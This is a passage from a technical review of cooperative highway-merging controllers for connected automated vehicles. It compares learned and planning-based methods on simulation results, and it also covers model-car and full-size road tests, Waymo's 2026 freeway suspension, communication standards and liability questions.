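Liu, Cai and colleagues lower τ from 2 to 0.05 during the first half of training, so the CAVs learn from everyone's situation at first and later mainly from the worst one. Training was unstable when τ was 0.05 from the start, because the CAVs concentrated on the hardest situations before they had learned basic coordination.

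The rest of the reward is the CAVs' average speed plus a bonus for getting through the bottleneck. Human drivers' speeds don't count, so the "worst-off" vehicle is always a CAV. A human driver who is stuck affects the reward only by getting in a CAV's way.

A set of rules uses the gap and the time to collision to correct risky actions chosen by the policy. The rules can cancel a lane change, slow the CAV during one, block acceleration or force braking. The next observation includes both the chosen action and the corrected one. One rule makes the CAV brake whenever the vehicle ahead is within a warning distance and the gap is shrinking, however slowly. This rule would probably apply often in dense traffic, where most gaps are short.

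### More vehicles and fewer lanes

Liu, Cai and colleagues trained DIACC with 25 vehicles, 10 of them CAVs. They then tested it without further training on another 1.3-kilometre road, with 20 to 40 vehicles and different mixtures of driving styles. Each run ends when all the vehicles have left or a collision occurs, so new traffic does not keep arriving at the bottleneck.

The table compares DIACC with all-human traffic. "Events" are the safety-critical events described earlier, which include near-collisions and emergency braking as well as crashes:

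| Lanes closed | Vehicles | CAVs | Speed, all human | Speed, DIACC | Events, all human | Events, DIACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 25, more cautious | 10 | 14.4 m/s | 19.1 m/s | 6.4% | 0% |
| A quarter | 25, more aggressive | 10 | 16.5 m/s | 20.5 m/s | 5.6% | 0% |
| A quarter | 30 | 9 | 15.2 m/s | 18.5 m/s | 8% | 0% |
| A quarter | 40 | 8 | 15.0 m/s | 17.2 m/s | 8% | 0% |
| Half | 25, more cautious | 10 | 10.6 m/s | 16.6 m/s | 8.8% | 4% |
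| Half | 25, more aggressive | 10 | 12.7 m/s | 15.9 m/s | 9.2% | 8% |
| Half | 30 | 9 | 9.3 m/s | 14.4 m/s | 20% | 20% |
| Half | 40 | 8 | 8.4 m/s | 12.7 m/s | 19% | 8.75% |

With a quarter of the lanes closed, DIACC had no safety-critical events in any test. With half closed, it increased speed by a larger percentage, but safety-critical events still occurred. They were as common as in all-human traffic when there were 30 vehicles, and less than half as common when there were 40.

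Chance probably explains much of the drop from 20 to 8.75 percent, since adding ten vehicles and removing one CAV is unlikely to make the bottleneck safer. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 10 percentage points for 30 vehicles and 4.4 for 40.

The tests also don't isolate the effect of density, because the share of CAVs falls from 40 to 20 percent as the number of vehicles rises from 25 to 40. The smaller speed gain with 40 vehicles and a quarter of the lanes closed could be due to heavier traffic, a lower share of CAVs, or both. A test with 40 vehicles, 16 of them CAVs, would keep the share at 40 percent and separate the two effects.

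The comparison with a simpler version of DIACC, which lacked the whole-road critic, is more informative because both versions faced the same traffic. Under the training conditions, with 25 vehicles and a quarter of the lanes closed, the simpler version was faster (20.8 versus 19.0 m/s), and neither had any events. With 40 vehicles and half the lanes closed, the full version was faster (12.7 versus 10.8 m/s) and had a lower event rate (8.75 versus 23.75 percent). The whole-road critic therefore seems to help most when the bottleneck is crowded.

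Fixed rules were sometimes safer than learned control. Liu, Cai and colleagues also tested CAVs that used SUMO's cooperative cruise control and cooperative lane changing. With half the lanes closed and more aggressive drivers, these CAVs had an event rate of 3.2 percent, compared with DIACC's 8 percent, and were only about 1 m/s slower. But with 40 vehicles and a quarter of the lanes closed, the same rules raised the event rate from 8 to 15 percent, while DIACC reduced it to zero.

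The test results don't show how much DIACC's own rules contributed to safety, because the version without action correction appears only in the training results. In training, collisions fell more slowly and less steadily with that version than with the full controller.

### Planning in heavier traffic

*Cooperative control method for freeway ramp merging in mixed traffic environments* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests a controller that plans each merge by searching through choices. When a ramp vehicle enters the control zone, the controller lists the gaps on the mainline. For each gap, it considers up to four options: the ramp vehicle merges without help, the vehicle behind the gap slows down, the vehicle ahead speeds up, or both make room. A mainline vehicle can help only if it is a CAV.

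The controller uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries promising options repeatedly without ignoring those it has rarely tried. It picks the next option by the highest score:

score = average reward + 1.414 × √(ln(total trials) / trials of this option)

Suppose the controller has tried one gap ten times, with an average reward of 0.6, and another twice, with an average of 0.5. Their scores are about 1.3 and 2.1, so it tries the second gap next, even though the first has a higher average reward.

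Before planning a merge in detail, the controller checks whether it is physically possible. A ramp vehicle travelling at 10 m/s must accelerate at 2 m/s² to cover 200 metres in 10 seconds, which a CAV can do. Covering the same distance in 6 seconds would take 7.8 m/s², more than twice the CAV's limit, so the controller rules it out. For the remaining options, it uses a direct formula to calculate the path with the least acceleration and jerk, because this is faster than a repeated numerical search.

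Wang, Deng and colleagues compared the tree search with no merging control and with a PID controller, which adjusts speed according to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. These are the average speeds with 20 percent CAVs and demand split equally between the mainline and the ramp:

| Total demand per hour | No control | PID | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 20.5 m/s | 23.3 m/s | 24.9 m/s |
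| 1,800 | 20.2 m/s | 20.6 m/s | 24.1 m/s |
| 2,200 | 19.3 m/s | 18.8 m/s | 22.6 m/s |

The PID controller helped at 1,400 vehicles an hour but did slightly worse than no control at 2,200. It reacts only to current traffic, whereas the tree search chooses a gap in advance. The tree search was the fastest at every demand, but its advantage over no control shrank from 22 to 17 percent.

With 60 percent CAVs and the highest demand, the tree search cut average delay by 68.92 percent compared with no control and by 24.67 percent compared with PID. The paper gives this demand as 2,200 vehicles an hour in its tables and 2,400 in its text. The percentages make the savings look larger than they are. Delay under the tree search was below 7 seconds per vehicle in every test, so its advantage over PID was at most 2.3 seconds.

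A demand of 2,200 vehicles an hour is close to the capacity of a real lane, but the simulated traffic shows little sign of congestion. When 80 percent of the vehicles came from the mainline, traffic without control averaged about 20.7 m/s at all three demands. Each run lasted only three minutes, so even if demand exceeded capacity by 200 vehicles an hour, the queue would grow by just ten vehicles. Much of the gain may therefore come from smoother and faster merges, and little from preventing jams.

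Wang, Wang and colleagues' HCOMC framework also plans merges, but its tests involve lighter traffic. If the mainline vehicle behind the chosen gap is a CAV, it can slow down or move into the other mainline lane. HCOMC finds the merging position and path with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate plans. It first looks for plans that would not require hard braking if the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly, then chooses among them by fuel use and efficiency.

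In the tests, vehicles in the lane next to the ramp are 5 seconds apart on average. In the other lane, the interval is 3, 5 or 7 seconds, which corresponds to 1,200, 720 or about 510 vehicles an hour. With 90 percent CAVs, traffic took this long to settle after a merge:

| Interval in the other lane | First in, first out | Game theory | HCOMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 26.1 s | 25.4 s | 11.8 s |
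| 5 s | 22.5 s | 19.0 s | 16.6 s |
| 3 s | 22.9 s | 19.2 s | 17.2 s |

HCOMC had a large advantage only when the other lane was nearly empty, because the mainline CAV could then change lanes instead of slowing down. Once that lane carried 720 vehicles an hour, the advantage over the game-theory controller fell from 13.6 seconds to 2.4 seconds. These results suggest that making room by changing lanes loses most of its value well before a road reaches capacity. The tests did not cover heavy traffic, since even the busiest lane carried only about half its capacity.

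### Learning and planning on the same road

A fair comparison of learning and planning needs the same road, demand and driver model for both. Lubars and colleagues ran one for a single merging vehicle. They trained a separate policy for each kind of traffic and tested each controller 4,000 times:

| Traffic | Vehicles per km | Crashes, learned | Time to merge, learned | Time to merge, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
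| 15 m/s, 1.6 s apart | 42 | 0.225% | 13.7 s | 14.5 s |
| 7 m/s, 2.8 s apart | 51 | 0.325% | 22.1 s | 25.7 s |
| 11 m/s, 1.6 s apart | 57 | 0.55% | 17.4 s | 20.3 s |
| 7 m/s, 2.2 s apart | 65 | 0.8% | 22.1 s | 28.6 s |
| 7 m/s, 1.6 s apart | 89 | 0.225% | 25.0 s | 29.8 s |

The planner never crashed, but it was slower than the learned policies. The difference was less than a second in the sparsest traffic, peaked at 6.5 seconds at 65 vehicles per kilometre, and fell to 4.8 seconds in the densest traffic. The planner can't account for mainline drivers making room when the vehicle starts to merge, so it waits for gaps that a learned policy can create.

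The learned policies performed badly in traffic denser than they had trained in. The policy trained at 65 vehicles per kilometre crashed in 21.2 percent of runs at 89 vehicles per kilometre, but in only 1 percent at 51. Density on a real highway changes throughout the day, so a policy needs training, or at least testing, across the whole range. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) trains at medium density and tests at every level on a two-lane road, but its on-ramp tests use only medium density.

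Li and colleagues also compared a learned controller with a planner for a single merging vehicle, and their results point the other way. Their planner merged 1.0 to 1.4 seconds sooner than the learned controller but crashed more often:

| Density label | Crashes, learned | Crashes, planner |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| High | 0.3% | 1.2% |

With 400 runs per setting, the low-density rates correspond to about 2 and 11 crashes, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences at medium and high density could easily be due to chance. Under the published formula, vehicles are further apart at "high" density than at "low". But both controllers took longer to merge in the high-density setting, which suggests the labels are right and the formula is wrong.

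The two studies may disagree because they prepared their controllers differently. Lubars and colleagues chose planner settings that made every test merge succeed, but gave their learned policy no safeguards. Li and colleagues gave their learned controller a cost limit and a shield. Chen and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle the question either, because they gave a supervisor to their learned controller but not to their planner.

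None of these comparisons includes the tree search or HCOMC. Neither Wang, Deng and colleagues nor Wang, Wang and colleagues included a learned controller in their tests. DIACC was tested only against simulated human drivers, SUMO's cooperative rules and other learned controllers. The tree search's 68.92 percent cut in delay can't be ranked against DIACC's 51 percent gain in speed with 40 vehicles and half the lanes closed, because the two figures come from different roads and measure different things.

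## From simulation to real roads

All the learned merging controllers described so far drove simulated vehicles. Tests with physical vehicles have each covered only part of the problem. Learned policies have guided scale-model cars through merges, full-size cars have merged using hand-written rules, and learned policies have driven full-size cars in public traffic for tasks other than merging.

| Test | Vehicles | Road | Controller | Public traffic |
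|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Delaware | 7 model cars, 1:25 scale | Roundabout | Learned | None |
| Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab, Germany | 3 model cars, 1:18 scale | Indoor network with ramps | Learned | None |
| University of Connecticut | Model cars, 1:10 scale | Lanes without a ramp | Learned, with a safety filter | None |
| Mcity, Michigan | 1 full-size car | Test site with an on-ramp | Optimisation | None |
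| Interstate 95, Virginia | 5 full-size cars | Express lanes with a ramp | Hand-written rules | None or light |
| Auburndale, Florida | Up to 5 full-size cars | Oval test track | Hand-written rules | None |
| Interstate 24, Nashville | 100 full-size cars | Highway | Learned, to smooth traffic | Yes |

### Learned policies on model cars

In *Simulation to Scaled City*, Jang, Remer and colleagues (2018) trained two CAVs to lead two lines of cars into a roundabout, where the lines would otherwise conflict. In simulation, one CAV learned to slow its line so that the other could enter first, much as a ramp meter would. They then transferred the policy to model cars without further training. The other five cars followed IDM, and a fixed rule made cars at one entrance wait if another car was too close.

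They trained one policy on exact data and another with random errors in its observations and accelerations:

| Controller of the leading cars | Average trip | Longest trip |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 15.7 s | 24.0 s |
| Learned, exact data | 15.7 s | 20.6 s |
| Learned, random errors | 14.8 s | 18.7 s |

On the model cars, the policy trained on exact data often mistimed the manoeuvre, and some of its collisions became pile-ups. The policy trained on inaccurate data slowed its line of cars consistently and caused no dangerous driving. Jang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to cope with errors in its data, so it could treat real friction and delays as further errors.

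The saving of 0.9 seconds per trip is uncertain because each learned policy's averages come from three runs and the IDM figures from only one. The cars also started in the same order every time, and overhead cameras located them to within a millimetre. According to *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024), a later study got better results by training against an adversary instead of adding random errors.

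Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, used a more varied road network, with an eight-lane intersection, a highway loop and ramps connecting them. They trained policies with MAPPO on the intersection alone, then tested them on the whole network, first in simulation and then with physical cars. The simulator carries out every action instantly and exactly, whereas the physical cars have motor delays and receive position data late and with errors. The cars also need an extra controller to turn the policy's actions into a path. The researchers found that both the imperfect conditions and the different control system made the policies perform worse.

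In early trials with five physical cars, collisions were so frequent that the team used only three cars in the main tests. Those tests consisted of 27 runs of 18 seconds each. The cars usually travel below 2 m/s, so their combined driving distance was less than about 3 kilometres.

*Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (Smith, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) focuses on delayed messages between vehicles. The researchers measured the radio delay between their model cars and trained policies in a simulator with the same delay. A control barrier function filtered the policies' actions, using a wider safety margin to allow for outdated positions. They report that this improved coordination and safety under realistic delays. The cars only kept or changed lanes. When the system finds no safe action, it makes an emergency stop, which could strand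 a car at the end of a ramp.

Beerwerth and colleagues point out that inertia, friction and delays do not shrink in proportion to a model car's size. They consider model cars useful for testing planning and communication software, but poor at representing interactions with the surroundings.

### Cooperative merging with full-size cars

*A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2019) reports tests of an Audi A3 at Mcity, a closed test site in Michigan. The controller used optimisation to calculate efficient speed profiles. Compared with a human driver, it raised fuel economy on the on-ramp section from 47.5 to 57.3 miles per gallon equivalent. It also cut travel time by 17 percent over the whole route, which included a roundabout and a speed reduction zone. These figures come from one car and do not measure the effect on other traffic.

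A test on the Interstate 95 express lanes in Virginia came closer to an ordinary highway merge. The Federal Highway Administration's *Applying Bundled Speed-Harmonization, Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control, and Cooperative-Merge Applications* (2021) describes the test, which used five cars from CARMA, the agency's cooperative driving programme. Computers controlled the cars' speed while people steered.

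Four cars formed a platoon on the mainline while a fifth waited on the ramp. A roadside unit estimated when the waiting car and the last car in the platoon would each reach the end of the merging area. The unit released the waiting car when the timing would let the car join safely behind the platoon, then sent it speed commands ten times a second.

The merge took 35 seconds on average under automated control and 36 seconds with human drivers. The ramp, the platoon's speed and the comfortable rate of acceleration were similar, which left little time to save. The clearer difference was in how steadily the cars kept their spacing, which stabilized after about 64 seconds under automated control but never met the same standard with human drivers. These results come from four automated runs and two manual ones.

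The test left out the hardest parts of merging. The fifth car was alone on the ramp and always joined at the back, so no other car had to open a gap. The team repeated only the automated runs in light traffic, so the test doesn't compare automated and manual driving in traffic.

The agency also used the results to estimate capacity. For platoons of five, it assumed that the first and last cars each follow 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead and the other three follow at 0.84 seconds. Five cars then pass every 5.52 seconds:

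capacity = 5 × 3,600 / 5.52 ≈ 3,261 vehicles per hour

The agency considers this figure close to the 3,190 vehicles per hour in its simulation. But only the 0.84 seconds is a measured average, and the calculation assumes an unbroken supply of platoons and no disturbances, so the agreement is weak evidence that a real lane could carry that much traffic. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Microscopic Simulation and Field Tests on I-95 Express Lanes in Northern Virginia* (2021) reports a field-test throughput "equivalent to more than 3,600" vehicles per hour, but that figure is also extrapolated from a handful of cars.

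Human drivers make such gains harder to achieve because a gap chosen in advance may close before the ramp car arrives. In the Virginia project's simulations, cooperative merging without upstream speed control raised throughput by 20 percent when 70 percent of vehicles were CAVs, but by less than 2 percent when 30 percent were.

The programme later moved to a closed 3.6-kilometre oval in Florida. The Federal Highway Administration's *Integrated Highway Prototype Using Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA)* (2025) reports that cars with more advanced automation could join a platoon from the front as well as the rear. The main test used three cars at 48 to 56 km/h, with simulated traffic data. The agency left two things to future tests, opening a gap in the middle of a platoon and driving this version on public roads. It also wants the cars to stay in their lanes more reliably at highway speed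 and to detect and avoid obstacles. Its reported throughput gains of up to 28 percent overall and 80 percent at a bottleneck come from simulation.

### Learned controllers in public traffic

Learned controllers have driven cars among the public on a much larger scale, but to smooth traffic rather than to merge. In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities and other partners, put 100 automated vehicles on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes months of planning by a team of more than 60 researchers. The 2024 paper on speed limit controllers calls the experiment the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic.

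The 100 cars were meant to reduce stop-and-go driving, as in the simulations by Kreidieh and colleagues, not to coordinate vehicles entering from a ramp. If all 100 passed through a lane carrying 2,000 vehicles an hour within the same hour, they would make up 5 percent of its traffic. That share was enough to weaken stop-and-go waves in some simulations, although smoothing traffic is harder on a highway with several lanes.

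Researchers have also used multi-agent reinforcement learning to set variable speed limits on Interstate 24. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes how researchers could evaluate the system with 276 cameras along 6.8 kilometres of the highway. The learned policies control the speed-limit signs, and drivers decide how closely to follow them.

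None of these tests put a learned cooperative merging controller in public traffic, so success in these tests does not show that one would work there. The Delaware cars merged with a learned policy but had no human drivers around them. The Virginia cars merged on a real highway with hand-written rules, and the Nashville cars used learned policies for a different task.

### How people respond to cooperative vehicles

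The road tests also provide little evidence on how ordinary drivers would treat a CAV that yields, hesitates or cuts in. In the manual runs in Virginia, the drivers knew the route, followed instructions to drive aggressively, normally or conservatively, and did not have to work out what an unfamiliar automated car was doing.

Driving simulators can test this without risking a crash. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Human Factors Study*, a notice from the US Transportation Research Board, announces one such experiment, which examined whether drivers could merge into a continuous stream of vehicles that were using cooperative cruise control. This differs from responding to a single CAV that slows to make room, because vehicles following each other closely leave the driver few gaps to choose from.

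It therefore remains uncertain whether drivers would exploit a CAV that always yields, though they would have a reason to. In the merges that Wang and colleagues recorded in China, ramp drivers who pushed in took a risk because some mainline drivers closed the gap. A driver could push in more safely in front of a car they know will never do this. They would have to recognise the car first, so CAVs that look like other cars might be harder to exploit.

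Always yielding could also delay traffic. In a lane carrying 2,000 vehicles an hour, each vehicle that enters ahead of a CAV delays it by about 1.8 seconds. If ten vehicles follow one another into the gap, the CAV and everyone behind it lose about 18 seconds. A controller could limit the delay by letting in only one vehicle per merge, but it would then have to close the gap safely even though the next driver might already be moving over.

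An experiment on this question would need many encounters. Suppose drivers cut in ahead of ordinary cars 20 percent of the time and ahead of CAVs 30 percent of the time. Detecting that difference with 80 percent probability, at the usual 5 percent significance level, would take about 290 independent encounters with each kind of car. The experiment would need more if a few drivers accounted for many of them. Drivers would also need to encounter CAVs repeatedly, since they may become bolder only after learning that the CAV gives way. The Nashville cameras track individual vehicles and could record such encounters in ordinary traffic.

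### Waymo's freeway service

Waymo's driverless cars have carried passengers on freeways, but they do not coordinate merges with other vehicles or roadside units. Their record is therefore not evidence about the cooperative controllers discussed here.

That service was interrupted twice in 2026. Holt (2026) reports in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that Waymo paused it in May after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and began to bring it back in late July. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

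The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The order covers both commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026).

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all five US areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on city streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel. As of 18 November, the DMV had given no date for driverless freeway rides to resume.

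Waymo's overall safety figures do not show how well its cars merge. Potter reports that the company claims 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Those figures cover all its driverless miles, so they could mask a weakness at on-ramps. The November incidents involved closed roads and police instructions, and Waymo says no one was hurt and there were no collisions on Route 101.

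The incidents are still relevant to merging controllers, because construction crews can shorten an acceleration lane with cones and police can hold traffic beside a ramp. The simulated merges described earlier include neither situation, so a policy trained on them could handle ordinary gaps perfectly without ever having been trained on a lane that ends 50 metres early.

### Radios and shared messages

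Cooperative merging also needs equipment that most cars do not have. The Virginia cars used dedicated short-range radios, and the team brought a roadside unit on a trailer. US regulators have since chosen a different technology, cellular vehicle-to-everything (C-V2X), for the radio band reserved for road safety. In a 2025 fact sheet, the Federal Highway Administration notes heavy demand for this band and proposes testing whether ordinary cellular networks could carry some of the messages.

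Vehicles from different makers must also interpret a request in the same way. The Florida project used three standards from SAE International, an engineering organisation. J3016 defines terms for the automation of a single vehicle, and J2735 defines message formats. J3216 defines terms for cooperative driving and distinguishes four levels of cooperation:

- A vehicle shares its present state, such as its position and speed.
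- It shares what it intends to do.
- It seeks agreement on a joint manoeuvre.
- It follows an instruction from another party.

In Florida, a merging car requested permission to join from the platoon's leader, which accepted, an example of agreement-seeking cooperation. In Virginia, the car followed instructions from a roadside unit. J3216 gives engineers shared terms for these arrangements, but a working system also needs rules for when an offer expires and what to do if no reply arrives. In Europe, the standards organisation ETSI has worked on a manoeuvre coordination service for exchanging planned and requested manoeuvres.

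Cars may have little time to agree on a gap. In Florida, the cars did not begin negotiating until the merging car was alongside the mainline. On a 150-metre merge lane, the minimum length the Virginia team required, a car at 25 m/s has six seconds to negotiate and change lanes. Starting earlier on the ramp would give it more time, but the gap it requests would then be more likely to change before it arrives.

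A CAV also has to know which nearby vehicle sent each message. Liu, Jahedinia and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Connected Vehicle Identification-Aware Mixed Traffic Freeway Cooperative Merging*, argue that earlier merging studies neglected this step. Suppose a car in the far lane agrees to slow down, but a position error makes it appear to be in the lane next to the ramp. The merging CAV may then expect a gap in front of a human driver who never received the request. Lanes are often about 3.7 metres wide, so 2-metre errors in opposite directions are enough to confuse two vehicles in neighbouring lanes.

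### Approval and liability

The Virginia test depended on an agreement between the Federal Highway Administration, the state transport department and Transurban, which operates the express lanes. When the lanes were closed to traffic, Transurban had to confirm that they were clear before each run. A permanent system would need rules for open traffic, including rules on who maintains the roadside units and what happens when one fails.

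Before it lifts its restriction on Waymo, California's DMV wants evidence that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards; a low average crash rate was not enough. This suggests that the developer of a learned merging policy would probably have to show how the policy handles specific dangers, such as a blocked ramp or a driver who refuses to yield. Retraining can change how the policy behaves in situations it used to handle well, so each new version would need to repeat at least some of the tests.

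Liability is harder to settle when a CAV slows down for someone else's benefit. Suppose a mainline CAV slows from 25 to 19 m/s to admit a ramp vehicle, and the driver behind copies its braking one second late. The gap between them shrinks by the drop in speed multiplied by the delay:

6 m/s × 1 s = 6 metres

A driver following a CAV at 0.8 seconds, the shortest target gap in Virginia's manual runs, starts 20 metres behind it and has 14 metres left if the CAV yields gently. If the CAV stops completely, the same delay uses up 25 metres and the driver hits it. Gentle yielding is therefore much easier to defend than stopping on the mainline, even though both help the ramp vehicle.

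Many US states presume that the driver behind is at fault in a rear-end crash, but evidence that the vehicle ahead stopped without good reason can weaken that presumption. If a CAV was hit from behind after stopping to let another vehicle merge, a court would have to decide whether that was a good enough reason to stop. The CAV's owner may object to paying any of the cost of the crash, since the stop saved time for other people.

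Roadside control adds more parties who could be at fault in a crash. In Virginia, the merging car handed direct control to the roadside unit, and a remote server sent speed commands to the platoon's leader. If a similar system released a car into an occupied gap, the fault could lie with the vehicle's maker, the software supplier or the road operator. Investigators would need synchronised records of what each vehicle detected, which messages it received and who issued the final command.
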